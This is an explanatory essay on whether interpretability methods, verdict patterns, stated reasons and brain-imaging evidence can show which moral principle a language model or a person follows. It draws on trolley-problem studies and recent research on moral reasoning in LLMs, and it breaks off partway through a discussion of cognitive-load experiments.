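# Can interpretability show which moral principle a model follows?

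## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to about 2014, when researchers began to inspect what image-recognition networks had learned. Since 2025, several groups have applied its methods to moral judgment, looking for the parts of a language model that change its answer when it is asked whether an act is right or wrong. Neuroscientists began a similar search in the human brain around 2001. The findings of both may seem to show which moral principle is behind the verdicts. A moral principle is a general rule about which features of an act make it right or wrong, and it covers untested cases as well as tested ones.

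In the philosophical case called Footbridge, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. In the companion case, Trolley, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Suppose a language model answers that pushing the stranger is wrong but diverting the trolley is acceptable. Researchers then study the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. They copy each head's activity from the Trolley run into the Footbridge run, and find ten heads for which this moves the answer from "wrong" towards "acceptable". What have they learned about the model's principle?

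They have learned that these ten heads carry something this answer depends on. But the two stories differ in several ways. The stranger's death is the means of saving the five in Footbridge but a side effect in Trolley, and Footbridge has a shove where Trolley has a switch. The heads could be carrying any of these differences. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 models for such heads and found that the heads are also used for verdicts on manners and prudence. Their paper, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, describes the same problem in a much shorter prompt. "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, asks for a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

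One can find out which moral principle a system follows without settling whether facts about brains or networks could ever show which principle is *correct*.

### The candidate principles

Act utilitarianism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on whether it maximises total well-being. If W(a) is the total well-being that results from act a, then a is right if and only if W(a) ≥ W(b) for every act b that the agent could do instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, in the classic version of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the quantity to maximise is the total good for everyone minus the total bad for everyone.

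The clause "nothing else matters" is demanding, and people tend to overlook it. Kahane and Shackel, in *Methodological Issues in the Scientific Study of Moral Judgement*, point out that a person who makes even one principled exception is not a utilitarian. For example, someone who would push the stranger to save five people, but not to make a whole universe ecstatically happy, is not a utilitarian, because they treat preventing harm and conferring benefits as different in kind.

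A deontological constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to people, even for the sake of a better outcome. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that a constraint in this sense does not come from a special relationship, so a parent's duty to her own child is not one. Some constraints are absolute, while others have a threshold, an amount at stake beyond which they no longer apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of an agent who may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. The threshold can be the same for every constraint, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes far less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

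Moral outlooks can therefore differ in how many constraints they contain and how high the thresholds of those constraints are. Having fewer constraints and lower thresholds brings an outlook closer to act utilitarianism. As Kahane and Shackel insist, it stays deontological as long as it contains at least one constraint, whatever the threshold.

The doctrine of double effect is a more specific proposal about which harms a constraint covers. It distinguishes harm that an agent intends as a means from harm that the agent merely foresees as a side effect, and it permits some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. For example, a bomber intends civilian deaths if he kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, but merely foresees them if he hits a munitions plant knowing that the blast will kill the neighbours. Lack of intent is never a sufficient excuse under the doctrine, which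 traditionally has four conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

In the trolley stories, the doctrine seems to explain why diverting the trolley is acceptable and pushing a person is not, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that philosophers dispute this. It also reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to describe a result as intentional when they disapprove of it. If something similar happens in a network, an internal signal for "intended harm" might result from the verdict rather than help cause it.

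The table sets out what five principles imply if deaths are the only thing at stake. The threshold numbers are arbitrary.

| Principle | Divert: one dies, five live | Push one to save two | Push one to save five | Push one to save a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | requires | requires | requires | requires |
| Constraint on killing as a means, threshold of three lives | permits | forbids | permits | permits |
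| Constraint on killing as a means, threshold of a hundred lives | permits | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Constraint on killing as a means, no threshold | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Constraint on all killing, no threshold | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The model in the opening case diverts but will not push someone to save five people, which fits the third and fourth rows. Its behavior might also fit the first row if the model has unusual beliefs about the facts. Kahane and Shackel note that many utilitarians expect very bad long-run results if people overcame their aversion to killing, and someone who expects that has a utilitarian reason not to push.

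### Three meanings of "implements"

Someone who claims that a model implements principle P could mean at least three things.

A model *conforms* to a moral principle P when its verdicts match the ones P gives. Conformity concerns only inputs and outputs, so a lookup table of P's verdicts would also conform to P.

*Mirroring* means that the model's internal causal structure has parts that correspond to the parts of P, connected in the corresponding way. If P is a constraint with a threshold, one part of the network would track whether someone's death is a means, another would track how many lives are at stake, and the verdict would depend on the two together as P requires. Changing the number inside the network from five to a thousand would then flip the verdict.

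In *consultation*, the model contains a representation of P itself, and its verdicts depend on that representation. The human parallel is a utilitarian philosopher who has the principle in mind and works out what it requires.

Evidence for one of these can fail to settle the others. Nearly any current language model can explain utilitarianism to a student, so it represents the principle in some form, but it may still reach its verdicts without using the principle at all. A network could mirror a threshold constraint without containing anything that represents the constraint as a whole, much as a pocket calculator adds without containing a statement of the laws of arithmetic. A network can also mirror a principle without conforming to it. If the part that tracks the number of lives miscounts, the network will give many wrong verdicts even though its structure is right.

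Kahane and Shackel draw a related distinction for people, between conforming to a moral theory, which means giving the same verdicts as the theory, and following it, which means giving those verdicts because of what the theory requires. They test someone who would push the stranger to save five by asking whether he would still push to save only two. A strict utilitarian should say yes, but someone who accepts a constraint with a low threshold may well say no, even though both would push to save five.

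Consultation is the clearest form of following. Mirroring has a good claim to count as well, at least where the match holds over a wide range of cases, though philosophers can reasonably disagree. Conformity alone does not amount to following, and conformity across more cases is not always enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Amartya Sen's argument that a constraint with a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts, in every possible case, as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own actions. If so, a system that conforms to one also conforms to the other, and only the reasons behind its verdicts could distinguish the two.

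### The whole agent and its parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished personal from subpersonal levels of explanation in 1969. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* explains what prompted this. Psychologists had begun to explain a capacity of the whole person, such as seeing how far away something is, by splitting it into smaller capacities, such as discriminating between inputs and evaluating information, and assigning each to a subsystem. Critics objected that only whole people discriminate and evaluate. Dennett defended the practice, arguing that the parts can resemble the whole closely enough for these words to apply to them, and that there is no regress as long as each layer of parts is simpler than the one above.

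Strictly, the personal/subpersonal distinction is between two kinds of explanation, and it leaves open how they relate. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) builds on Drayson's work and likewise applies the distinction to representations rather than to things in the world. But most writers also use the terms for states. Personal-level states, such as judgments and beliefs, belong to the whole agent, and subpersonal states are the processes inside the agent that produce them.

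The distinction matters because a moral judgment with a particular content belongs to the personal level, while brain scans and attention heads give evidence about the subpersonal level. The two levels need not correspond neatly. For example, recognising a face seems no different in ordinary experience from other kinds of seeing, but Kahane and Shackel note that scientists widely believe the brain has a dedicated module for it. Kahane and Shackel also argue that researchers have to establish which judgment a subject is making before they look for its causes, or they will end up explaining something else.

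Whether language models have beliefs is contested. A reader who doubts that they do can take a model's upper level to consist of its verdicts and its dispositions to give them.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed a different division, which applies to any device that processes information. He used a cash register as an example. The top level describes what the device computes and why. The register adds, because addition fits our rules for combining prices (for instance, the order of the goods should not change the bill). The middle level describes the algorithm and how the numbers are represented. The register might use decimal digits and carry a one whenever a column exceeds nine. The bottom level describes the hardware that carries out the algorithm, which could be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil.

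The levels constrain each other only loosely. The child and the register can use the same algorithm on completely different hardware, and two registers can compute the same sums with different algorithms.

For moral verdicts, the top level is the mapping from features of an act to "right" or "wrong", and the reason for that mapping. The middle level might be "check whether the death is a means, count the lives, compare with the threshold", or "find the most similar story in memory and repeat its verdict". For a language model, the bottom level is strictly a computer chip, but the same network runs on many chips, so researchers usually find it more useful to treat heads and neurons as the hardware. The realisation of a judgment is the set of physical or computational processes that produce it in a brain or a network, so the word covers the two lower levels. Finding ten heads is a discovery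 about realisation. It becomes a discovery about the algorithm once someone can say what the heads compute, and inferring a principle from the algorithm takes a further argument.

### The tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its *hidden state*, and the model's answer depends on the hidden state of the last token. *Attention heads* add information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state, and *neurons* are small units that transform the information already there. A *direction* is a vector in the space of hidden states. Attention heads, neurons and directions are all *components*, which are parts of the network that researchers can study separately.

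*Activation patching*, the method used in the opening case, copies a component's activity from one prompt's run into another's to see how the answer changes. *Ablation* removes a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. *Steering* adds a direction to the hidden state to shift the answers. All three are interventions, so they give evidence about causes.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the hidden states, such as whether a story involves harm as a means. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues call for care on this point.

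A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a large learned set. Researchers label features by looking at the texts on which they are active, and each label is a hypothesis. Liga and colleagues describe a feature as a coordinate of the approximation, with no guarantee that it matches an established concept. Anyone who looks only at features will miss whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

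### Two senses of "confirm"

Evidence E confirms hypothesis H in the weak sense when it raises H's probability, that is, when P(H | E) > P(H). This happens whenever E is more likely if H is true than if H is false. Evidence confirms H in the strong sense when it establishes H, which requires that H end up with a high probability and its serious rivals with low ones. Scientists use the word both ways, and readers can easily mistake a result that confirms a hypothesis in the weak sense for one that establishes it.

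An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose three hypotheses about the model in the opening case are equally likely at the start: it follows a constraint on harm as a means, it follows a constraint on harm by direct physical force, or it repeats a stock answer to famous trolley stories. The researchers then find that the same ten heads move the verdict in fifty newly written stories without a trolley. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.9 under each constraint hypothesis and 0.3 under the stock answer. The probability of the constraint on harm as a means rises from 0.33 to 0.43, so the finding confirms it in the weak sense. But the constraint on physical force also rises to 0.43, while the stock answer falls to 0.14. Fifty more stories of the same kind could nearly eliminate the stock answer, but the two constraints would remain equally probable. To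 separate them, the researchers need stories that have one feature without the other, such as one where a remote switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, so that his death is a means but nobody touches him.

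## What verdicts and stated reasons show

The verdicts someone gives on particular cases are the most direct evidence of their moral principle. How much these verdicts reveal depends on the cases, and famous cases are often a poor choice.

### Four cases and four principles

A bystander could divert a trolley to save five people, push a man into its path to save five, drop him through a remote-controlled trapdoor to save five, or push him to save only two.

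The table gives the verdicts of four principles. A threshold of five means that the constraint stops applying once the act would save five people. Personal force is force from the agent's own muscles, as in a shove. The constraint on personal force has a threshold here that none of the four cases reaches.

| Principle | Divert to save five | Push to save five | Trapdoor to save five | Push to save two |
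|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | required | required | required | required |
| Constraint on harm as a means, threshold of five | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Constraint on harm as a means, high threshold | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Constraint on harm by personal force, high threshold | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

Asking about diverting the trolley is nearly useless as a test, however many variations are used, because every principle in the table allows it. Asking about pushing someone to save five is more informative. Someone who approves is either a utilitarian or accepts a constraint with a low threshold, and asking about pushing to save two will separate these. Someone who disapproves accepts a constraint with a high threshold, and asking about the trapdoor will show whether the constraint concerns means or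 personal force. Two well-chosen questions can therefore pick out one row of the table.

The wording of the question matters too. Asking whether the bystander must divert, not just whether he may, would separate utilitarianism from the other rows. Kahane and Shackel complain that many experiments asked whether an act was "appropriate", which could mean either, and that others asked people what they would do. They cite Borg and colleagues (2006), who asked both whether an act was wrong and whether the participant would do it. In cases like Footbridge, 69% called the act wrong, which suggests that 31% thought it permissible, but only 8% said they would do it. The gap could come from squeamishness or a belief that the act is allowed but not required.

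Even perfect answers to all four questions only distinguish among the four rows. Someone who accepts a constraint against harm that is *both* a means and done by personal force will give verdicts that match the last row in every column. To tell them apart from someone who objects to personal force as such, we need a case where a person happens to be in the agent's way and the agent knocks him to his death without using him as a means.

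### What people's verdicts depend on

Psychologists have run experiments on most of these contrasts. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used 18 pairs of stories. The two stories in each pair differed in only one factor. Six pairs compared harm by action with harm by omission, six compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and six compared harm with and without physical contact. The 332 participants rated each act online from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

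In one story, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar to save five people. In another, Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar. In a third, Dennis pulls a lever that redirects the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track. Participants rated Frank's act 1.07 points lower on average than Evan's, which involved no physical contact. They rated Evan's act 0.50 points lower than Dennis's, in which the death was a side effect rather than a means of saving the five. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 17 of the 18 pairs of stories.

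Cushman and colleagues use "principle" for any single factor that consistently changes judgments when it varies, and they make no assumption about the psychology behind it. This is much weaker than a general rule about what makes acts wrong, so finding three principles doesn't show that people follow three such rules. The results are also averages over many people. The standard deviation of the difference between Evan and Dennis was 1.68 points, more than three times the average difference, so many participants may have seen no difference or the opposite one.

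A shove also combines touching the victim, standing close to him and using one's muscles on him (personal force). Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, separated these by giving each participant one of four versions of Footbridge. The agent pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor with a switch while standing next to him, or opens it with a remote switch. Neither closeness (p = .74) nor contact (p = .23) made a significant difference, but personal force did. People found using the pole less acceptable than using the nearby switch (p = .006, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations). Greene and colleagues conclude that the earlier effect of contact was really an effect of personal force.

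A repeat of the test used a different story, in which the agent has to remove a passenger from an overloaded speedboat to reach five drowning swimmers. On the seven-point scale, pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing him out with an oar scored 2.33, while accelerating so that he fell off the back scored 3.3.

The same study also tested whether people reject pushing because they doubt it would work. After judging the footbridge cases, participants estimated how likely the plan was to go as described, better, or worse. Those who expected a worse outcome rated the act less acceptable, but personal force still mattered after controlling for these expectations. An unstated utilitarian calculation that the plan might go badly is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

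A further experiment, with 366 participants, tested the missing case, personal force without harm as a means. The agent must run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch in time, and he will knock someone off it on the way. Participants found this about as acceptable as two cases without personal force, in which a trolley is turned onto a looping track with a person on it. In one, the person's body stops the trolley, so his death is a means. In the other, a heavy weight behind him stops it. Acceptability was significantly lower only when the agent deliberately pushed the person on the footbridge out of his way.

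This seems to favour the combined constraint, which applies to harm that is both a means and done by personal force. But when Greene and colleagues reanalysed 19 stories from the 2006 experiment, the ratings fit that constraint only partly. Without personal force, acts that used harm as a means averaged 3.58, and acts with harm as a side effect averaged 4.25. With personal force, the averages were 2.92 and 4.53. Personal force lowered the ratings only where the harm was a means, as the combined constraint predicts, but using harm as a means seemed to lower them even without personal force.

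Greene (2016) accepts in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that the two factors do not explain everything. For example, people judge the looping track differently from the trapdoor, although both cases use a death as a means, neither involves personal force, and both trade one life for five. No rule based only on these factors could produce that difference. But he knew of no theory that fitted the data better.

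### Conforming in some cases

Suppose someone approves of pushing the man to save five. Researchers have often called this a utilitarian judgment, but Kahane and Shackel argue that it merely agrees with utilitarianism in this one case.

They compare it to lying. If someone thinks it permissible to lie to prevent a murder, we conclude that they think preventing the murder is more important, not that they see nothing wrong with lying. Likewise, someone who would push the man may accept a constraint on killing but think that five lives outweigh it. We can test this by lowering the stakes, as in the last column of the table.

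Lowering the stakes is not enough, however, because even a person who maximised well-being in every case of this kind could still believe that we must never break promises, or that we may favour our own families over strangers. Utilitarianism is a claim about all moral choices, so the evidence for it has to come from many kinds of choice. Kahane and Shackel report unpublished research that found no significant positive correlation between people's answers to dilemmas about killing to save several others and their answers to dilemmas about lying to prevent a serious harm. They also knew of no participant in any published experiment who had chosen the welfare-maximising option every time. They think limits of memory or attention could not easily explain this, because the utilitarian principle is so simple.

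Verdicts in trolley cases cannot establish that someone is a utilitarian, however many of them fit the theory, though one principled exception is enough to rule it out. Refusing to push the man in the footbridge case does not make someone a Kantian either, because Kant's ethics is a whole theory that sometimes conflicts with common sense.

Kahane and Shackel therefore propose to describe people by how many constraints they accept and how high they set the threshold for each. A researcher can estimate a threshold by raising the number of lives at stake until the verdict changes, and can look for further constraints by changing the kind of wrong, from killing to lying to breaking a promise. This is better than sorting people into utilitarians and deontologists, but a count of constraints leaves out what each one forbids. The last two rows of the table each have one constraint with the same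 high threshold, yet their verdicts on the trapdoor differ.

Researchers need a narrow set of closely matched cases to study the processes behind one distinction, but a wide and varied set to find someone's general outlook. Kahane and Shackel think it unlikely that one set can serve both purposes, and expect that researchers will need two. Using both is practical with a language model, because it can answer thousands of questions.

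### Moral grammar

One research programme deliberately starts from verdicts. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice to describing a speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers know that "Is the man who is tall happy?" is grammatical and that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is not, though few could state the rule. A linguist tries to find rules that correctly classify these sentences and sentences nobody has yet uttered.

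The legal scholar John Mikhail turned the comparison into a research programme for psychology. He argues that a moral grammar needs one part that turns a story into a description of the act and another that applies rules to this description. The description covers which events cause which, what the agent is trying to achieve, and which events are means to that goal. His rules include a prohibition on intentionally harming someone by contact they have not consented to and a version of the doctrine of double effect. The prohibition applies in Footbridge because the description contains harmful contact as a means, while double effect can permit the harmful contact in Trolley because it is a side effect.

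Researchers first state the principles that fit people's judgments, and only then ask how the brain implements them. In Marr's terms, they begin at the top level. The argument for this order is that someone who examines a brain or a network without a precise account of what it computes will not know which differences to look for.

The programme also borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes competence as a speaker's underlying knowledge of the language, and performance as the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. A tired speaker can produce an ungrammatical sentence without having lost the rule. Similarly, an odd moral verdict could be a slip rather than evidence against a proposed principle. This reasoning is reasonable, but it can also be used to protect a favoured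 principle from any counterexample. Anyone who calls a verdict a slip should have evidence that the person was distracted or confused, and the verdict should change when the person has time to think.

But there may be no principles to find. Kahane and Shackel doubt that most people without philosophical training have beliefs systematic enough to count as a moral theory. They think it more likely that these people hold a messy collection of fairly specific rules and considerations. If so, a researcher who fits an elegant rule to the verdicts makes the thinking behind them look more systematic than it is.

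Some experimental evidence supports a version of this worry. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the contrasts between acts and omissions, and between means and side effects, also affect nonmoral judgments. They present evidence that the contrasts influence moral verdicts through these nonmoral judgments. Someone might therefore judge harm used as a means more harshly without having a moral rule about means. They might follow only a simple rule against intentionally causing harm, but be readier to see a harm as caused, or as intended, when it is a means.

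I find this more damaging to particular grammars than to the search for one.

Mikhail's programme already separates the description of an act from the rules applied to it, and the description need not be specifically moral. A messy collection of rules still makes predictions about new cases, if only within small areas. A system that only stored verdicts, by contrast, would have no principle at all. Researchers should consider all of these possibilities, because a good fit to familiar cases does not rule out any of them.

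### The reasons people give

Cushman and colleagues tried the shortcut of asking people why they judged as they did. After the ratings, they showed each participant, side by side, pairs of stories that the participant had judged differently, and asked for a justification of the difference. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named a real difference between the stories that could account for the participant's verdicts.

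| | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Unsure how to justify the difference | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |

People could usually explain why they thought an action worse than an omission. Most could not explain why they judged harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. Some said they must have pressed the wrong button, or made claims that contradicted the story. When the cases differed in physical contact, many people could name the difference but were reluctant to endorse it as morally important.

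In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007) examined double effect on its own, using a large set of responses collected online. Participants gave verdicts that followed a pattern they often could not explain. Cushman and Greene (2011) conclude more generally that people sometimes judge in line with well-known philosophical principles without being explicitly aware of them, and add that some of these patterns are in place by early childhood.

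A person who cannot state a principle may therefore still be sensitive to the factors it mentions. Conversely, someone who states a suitable principle may have made it up when asked, and Cushman and colleagues grant that this is possible even for actions and omissions. Their results establish that most people have the knowledge they would need to reason from that principle, but not that they did reason from it.

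Stated reasons still have some value as evidence. Kahane and Shackel interpret the work of Hauser and colleagues as tentative evidence that people's awareness of a principle sometimes helped produce their judgment. They recommend using stated reasons and patterns of verdicts together.

### The reasons language models give

Language models produce reasons far more readily than people do. A model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it, so reasoning can help cause an answer only if the model writes it before the answer. An explanation written afterward may still describe the cause correctly.

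Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 short dilemmas for *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. More than fifty models answered, sometimes reasoning before they decided and sometimes after. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted their reasons into 16 types. The researchers had classed eight types as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally.

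Samway and colleagues scored each set of reasons from −1 (entirely deontological) to +1 (entirely consequentialist). Explanations given after the decision averaged 0.230. Reasoning before the decision averaged 0.052, which is close to an even balance and leans very slightly consequentialist. They describe this earlier reasoning as tending to favour deontological principles, which is true only relative to the later explanations.

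Models that reasoned first gave fewer consequentialist reasons than models that decided first, but made more of the choices that a utilitarian would make. When the groups were of unequal size, they saved the larger group 79% of the time, against 64% for models that decided first. The way the reasons were labelled may partly explain this. Models that often appealed to equality also tended to save the larger group, and equality was classed as a deontological reason, although utilitarians also hold that each person's well-being counts equally. The researchers acknowledge that many of their 16 reasons could belong to either theory.

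A bigger limitation is that these dilemmas do not involve a constraint in the relevant sense, so they cannot show whether a model accepts one. The car will hit somebody whatever happens, and nobody's death is a means of saving anyone else, so all 640 cases are closer to diverting the trolley than to pushing the man. A model that saved the larger group every time could fit any row of the table.

Samway and colleagues found that reasons given before a decision correlated more strongly with how often the larger group was saved than reasons given afterward. They take this to suggest that reasoning given before the answer is the more faithful guide to the decision, but say they cannot establish causation. A model might settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads up to it. Changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too would be a more direct test of whether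 the reasons affect the decision.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) take a more sceptical view. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. People at the lowest stage reason about avoiding punishment, those at the fourth about social rules, and those at the highest about universal principles. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about stolen food, and had other models assign a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

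86% of the responses were at the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. Small models scored almost as high as large ones, and scores hardly changed from one dilemma to another. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training has taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk normally reflects.

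That may well be right, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers treat similar scores across dilemmas as a sign that the models are not really reasoning. Yet a thoughtful philosopher would probably also score high on all six dilemmas, since the stage describes the type of reason given, and different reasons of the same type can suit different problems. The mismatch between reasons and choices is harder to dismiss, but Kohlberg designed his stages to classify reasons, and people at the same stage can reach opposite decisions, so a choice may not have a stage of its own. Reasons and choices were also strongly associated across all the models.

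Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the top of Kohlberg's scale resembles what developers train models to say, which could raise the scores without reflecting how the models decide. They distinguish their finding about the models' language from their hypothesis about what produces it, and say that establishing the hypothesis would require evidence from inside the models.

Both studies used language models to classify the reasons. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) objects to this practice when the judge itself has to be morally sensitive, and compares it to students marking each other's homework. The objection is weaker when the judge only has to recognise which reason a text mentions. Samway and colleagues checked a sample of these classifications against human labels and found reasonably good agreement (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). Kasat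 and colleagues compared three judge models, which gave similar average scores, but had no human labels for comparison.

### Right answers without moral reasoning

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, or for no moral reason at all. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) addresses this problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, the paper's central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

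The main obstacle here is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Language models are trained on most of the published dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may reproduce something in that data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Trolley problems are among the worst test material because the standard verdicts on Trolley and Footbridge appear many times in any model's training data. A model can repeat those verdicts without distinguishing a death that is a means from one that is a side effect.

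Haas and colleagues recommend asking questions that a model is unlikely to have seen, designed so that the familiar answer is wrong. They also recommend changing the details of a scenario one at a time, including details that should make no difference. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent system should take the party into account. It should ignore whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

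Current models have trouble giving stable verdicts. Haas and colleagues mention a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short open answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very slight changes to the labels in a prompt can alter the conclusions a researcher would draw about a model's moral preferences. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models outperformed non-expert humans on standard moral vignettes, but that several did worse when the relevant features were buried among irrelevant ones. Newer models may be steadier than the ones tested, but a researcher who has asked a question in only one format does not yet know whether the model has a stable verdict to explain.

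Haas and colleagues also point out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. It may recommend pushing the man when asked to answer as a utilitarian adviser, but not when asked to answer as a priest. Anyone asking which principle a model follows therefore has to specify the conditions, because the answer may change with them.

A system could be morally competent in this sense without following a particular principle, because it might respond to all the right considerations but weigh them differently from case to case. Another system might apply a bad principle with perfect consistency. The recommended tests are still useful for studying both whether a system is competent and whether it follows a principle. To apply them to the four trolley cases, a researcher could move the story to a flooded mine, where a worker's body would block a pipe and save the miners below.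 The researcher would then vary whether someone shoves the worker or opens a hatch under him and whether five miners or two are in danger, along with the names, the weekday and the format of the question. If only the shove changed the verdict, that would be evidence for a constraint on personal force. A model might still recognise the story as a trolley problem and repeat what it has read about trolleys. New settings make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because a system that applies a principle must also notice what the mine and the trolley have in common.

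## What brain imaging and brain damage show

Several principles can fit the same verdicts, so researchers have looked for further evidence in the processes that produce those verdicts. In people, most of this work has tested psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. The theory distinguishes automatic processes, which are fast, effortless and unconscious, from controlled processes, which are slower and involve deliberate thought. Kahane (2012, *On the Wrong Track*) reduces it to the claims that automatic processing generates deontological judgments and that controlled processing generates utilitarian ones.

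According to the theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death in Footbridge sets off an immediate emotional reaction, which leads most people to judge that pushing him is wrong. A minority overcome the reaction by reasoning that five lives matter more than one. The reaction to diverting a trolley is much weaker, so most people accept killing one person to save five.

The two claims need separate evidence, since people who refuse to push could be reacting automatically even if those who approve are too. Evidence about emotion is also not quite evidence about automaticity, because a reaction can be automatic without involving emotion. Kahane's example is noticing that a sentence is ungrammatical. He also distinguishes a modest version of the theory, which covers only trolley-like cases, from a grand version, which covers moral judgment in general. Greene defends the grand version, but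 nearly all the experiments concern the modest one.

### The imaging studies of 2001 and 2004

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It can show that a brain region is more active during one task than during another.

In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), Greene and his co-authors scanned people while they considered moral and nonmoral dilemmas. They divided the moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal". A personal dilemma is one in which the act is likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm does not come from deflecting an existing threat onto them. Footbridge is therefore personal and Trolley is impersonal.

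*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reviews the results. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which researchers at the time associated with emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas associated with working memory. Participants were also unusually slow to call a personal harm "appropriate". Greene and his co-authors compared this to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and slow down when the word names a different colour.

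The study compared brain scans across dilemmas, not across answers, so someone who decided to push the man might have had the same emotional response as someone who refused. It did compare response times across answers, but McGuire and colleagues (2009) traced the slowing to a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the act. Nearly everyone presumably rejected these at once, which made refusals look fast on average. Without these dilemmas, people were slower on personal dilemmas than on impersonal ones, whatever they answered. Quinlan and Cohen report that Greene largely accepted this criticism.

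In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene, Nystrom and colleagues compared different answers to the same kind of dilemma. In one dilemma, people hiding from danger can save themselves only by killing a crying baby. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper side of the frontal lobes involved in abstract reasoning and cognitive control, was more active when participants approved of such harms. The anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict between responses, was more active during difficult personal dilemmas than during easy ones.

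This is better evidence because it links brain activity to what people decided, but it covers only half of the theory. Quinlan and Cohen point out that the 2004 study did not report more activity in emotional areas when people refused. In fact, activity in one area associated with emotion predicted approval. Greene and his co-authors acknowledged that this challenged the simple view that utilitarian judgment is cognitive and other judgment is emotional.

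Reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from an active brain region, also gives weak evidence when the region has many functions. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, for example, is involved in working memory and in many kinds of decision. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it is active in 80% of tasks that involve controlled reasoning and in 60% of tasks that do not. If we initially gave controlled reasoning a 50% chance, observing the activity should raise our estimate only to 57%.

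### Adding a second task

If approving of a sacrifice takes controlled reasoning, then giving people something else to think about should make approving harder. In a 2008 study by Greene and others, participants read dilemmas like Footbridge while digits scrolled across the screen, and had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This cognitive load slowed people down when they approved of the harm but not when they refused, and it did not change how many approved.

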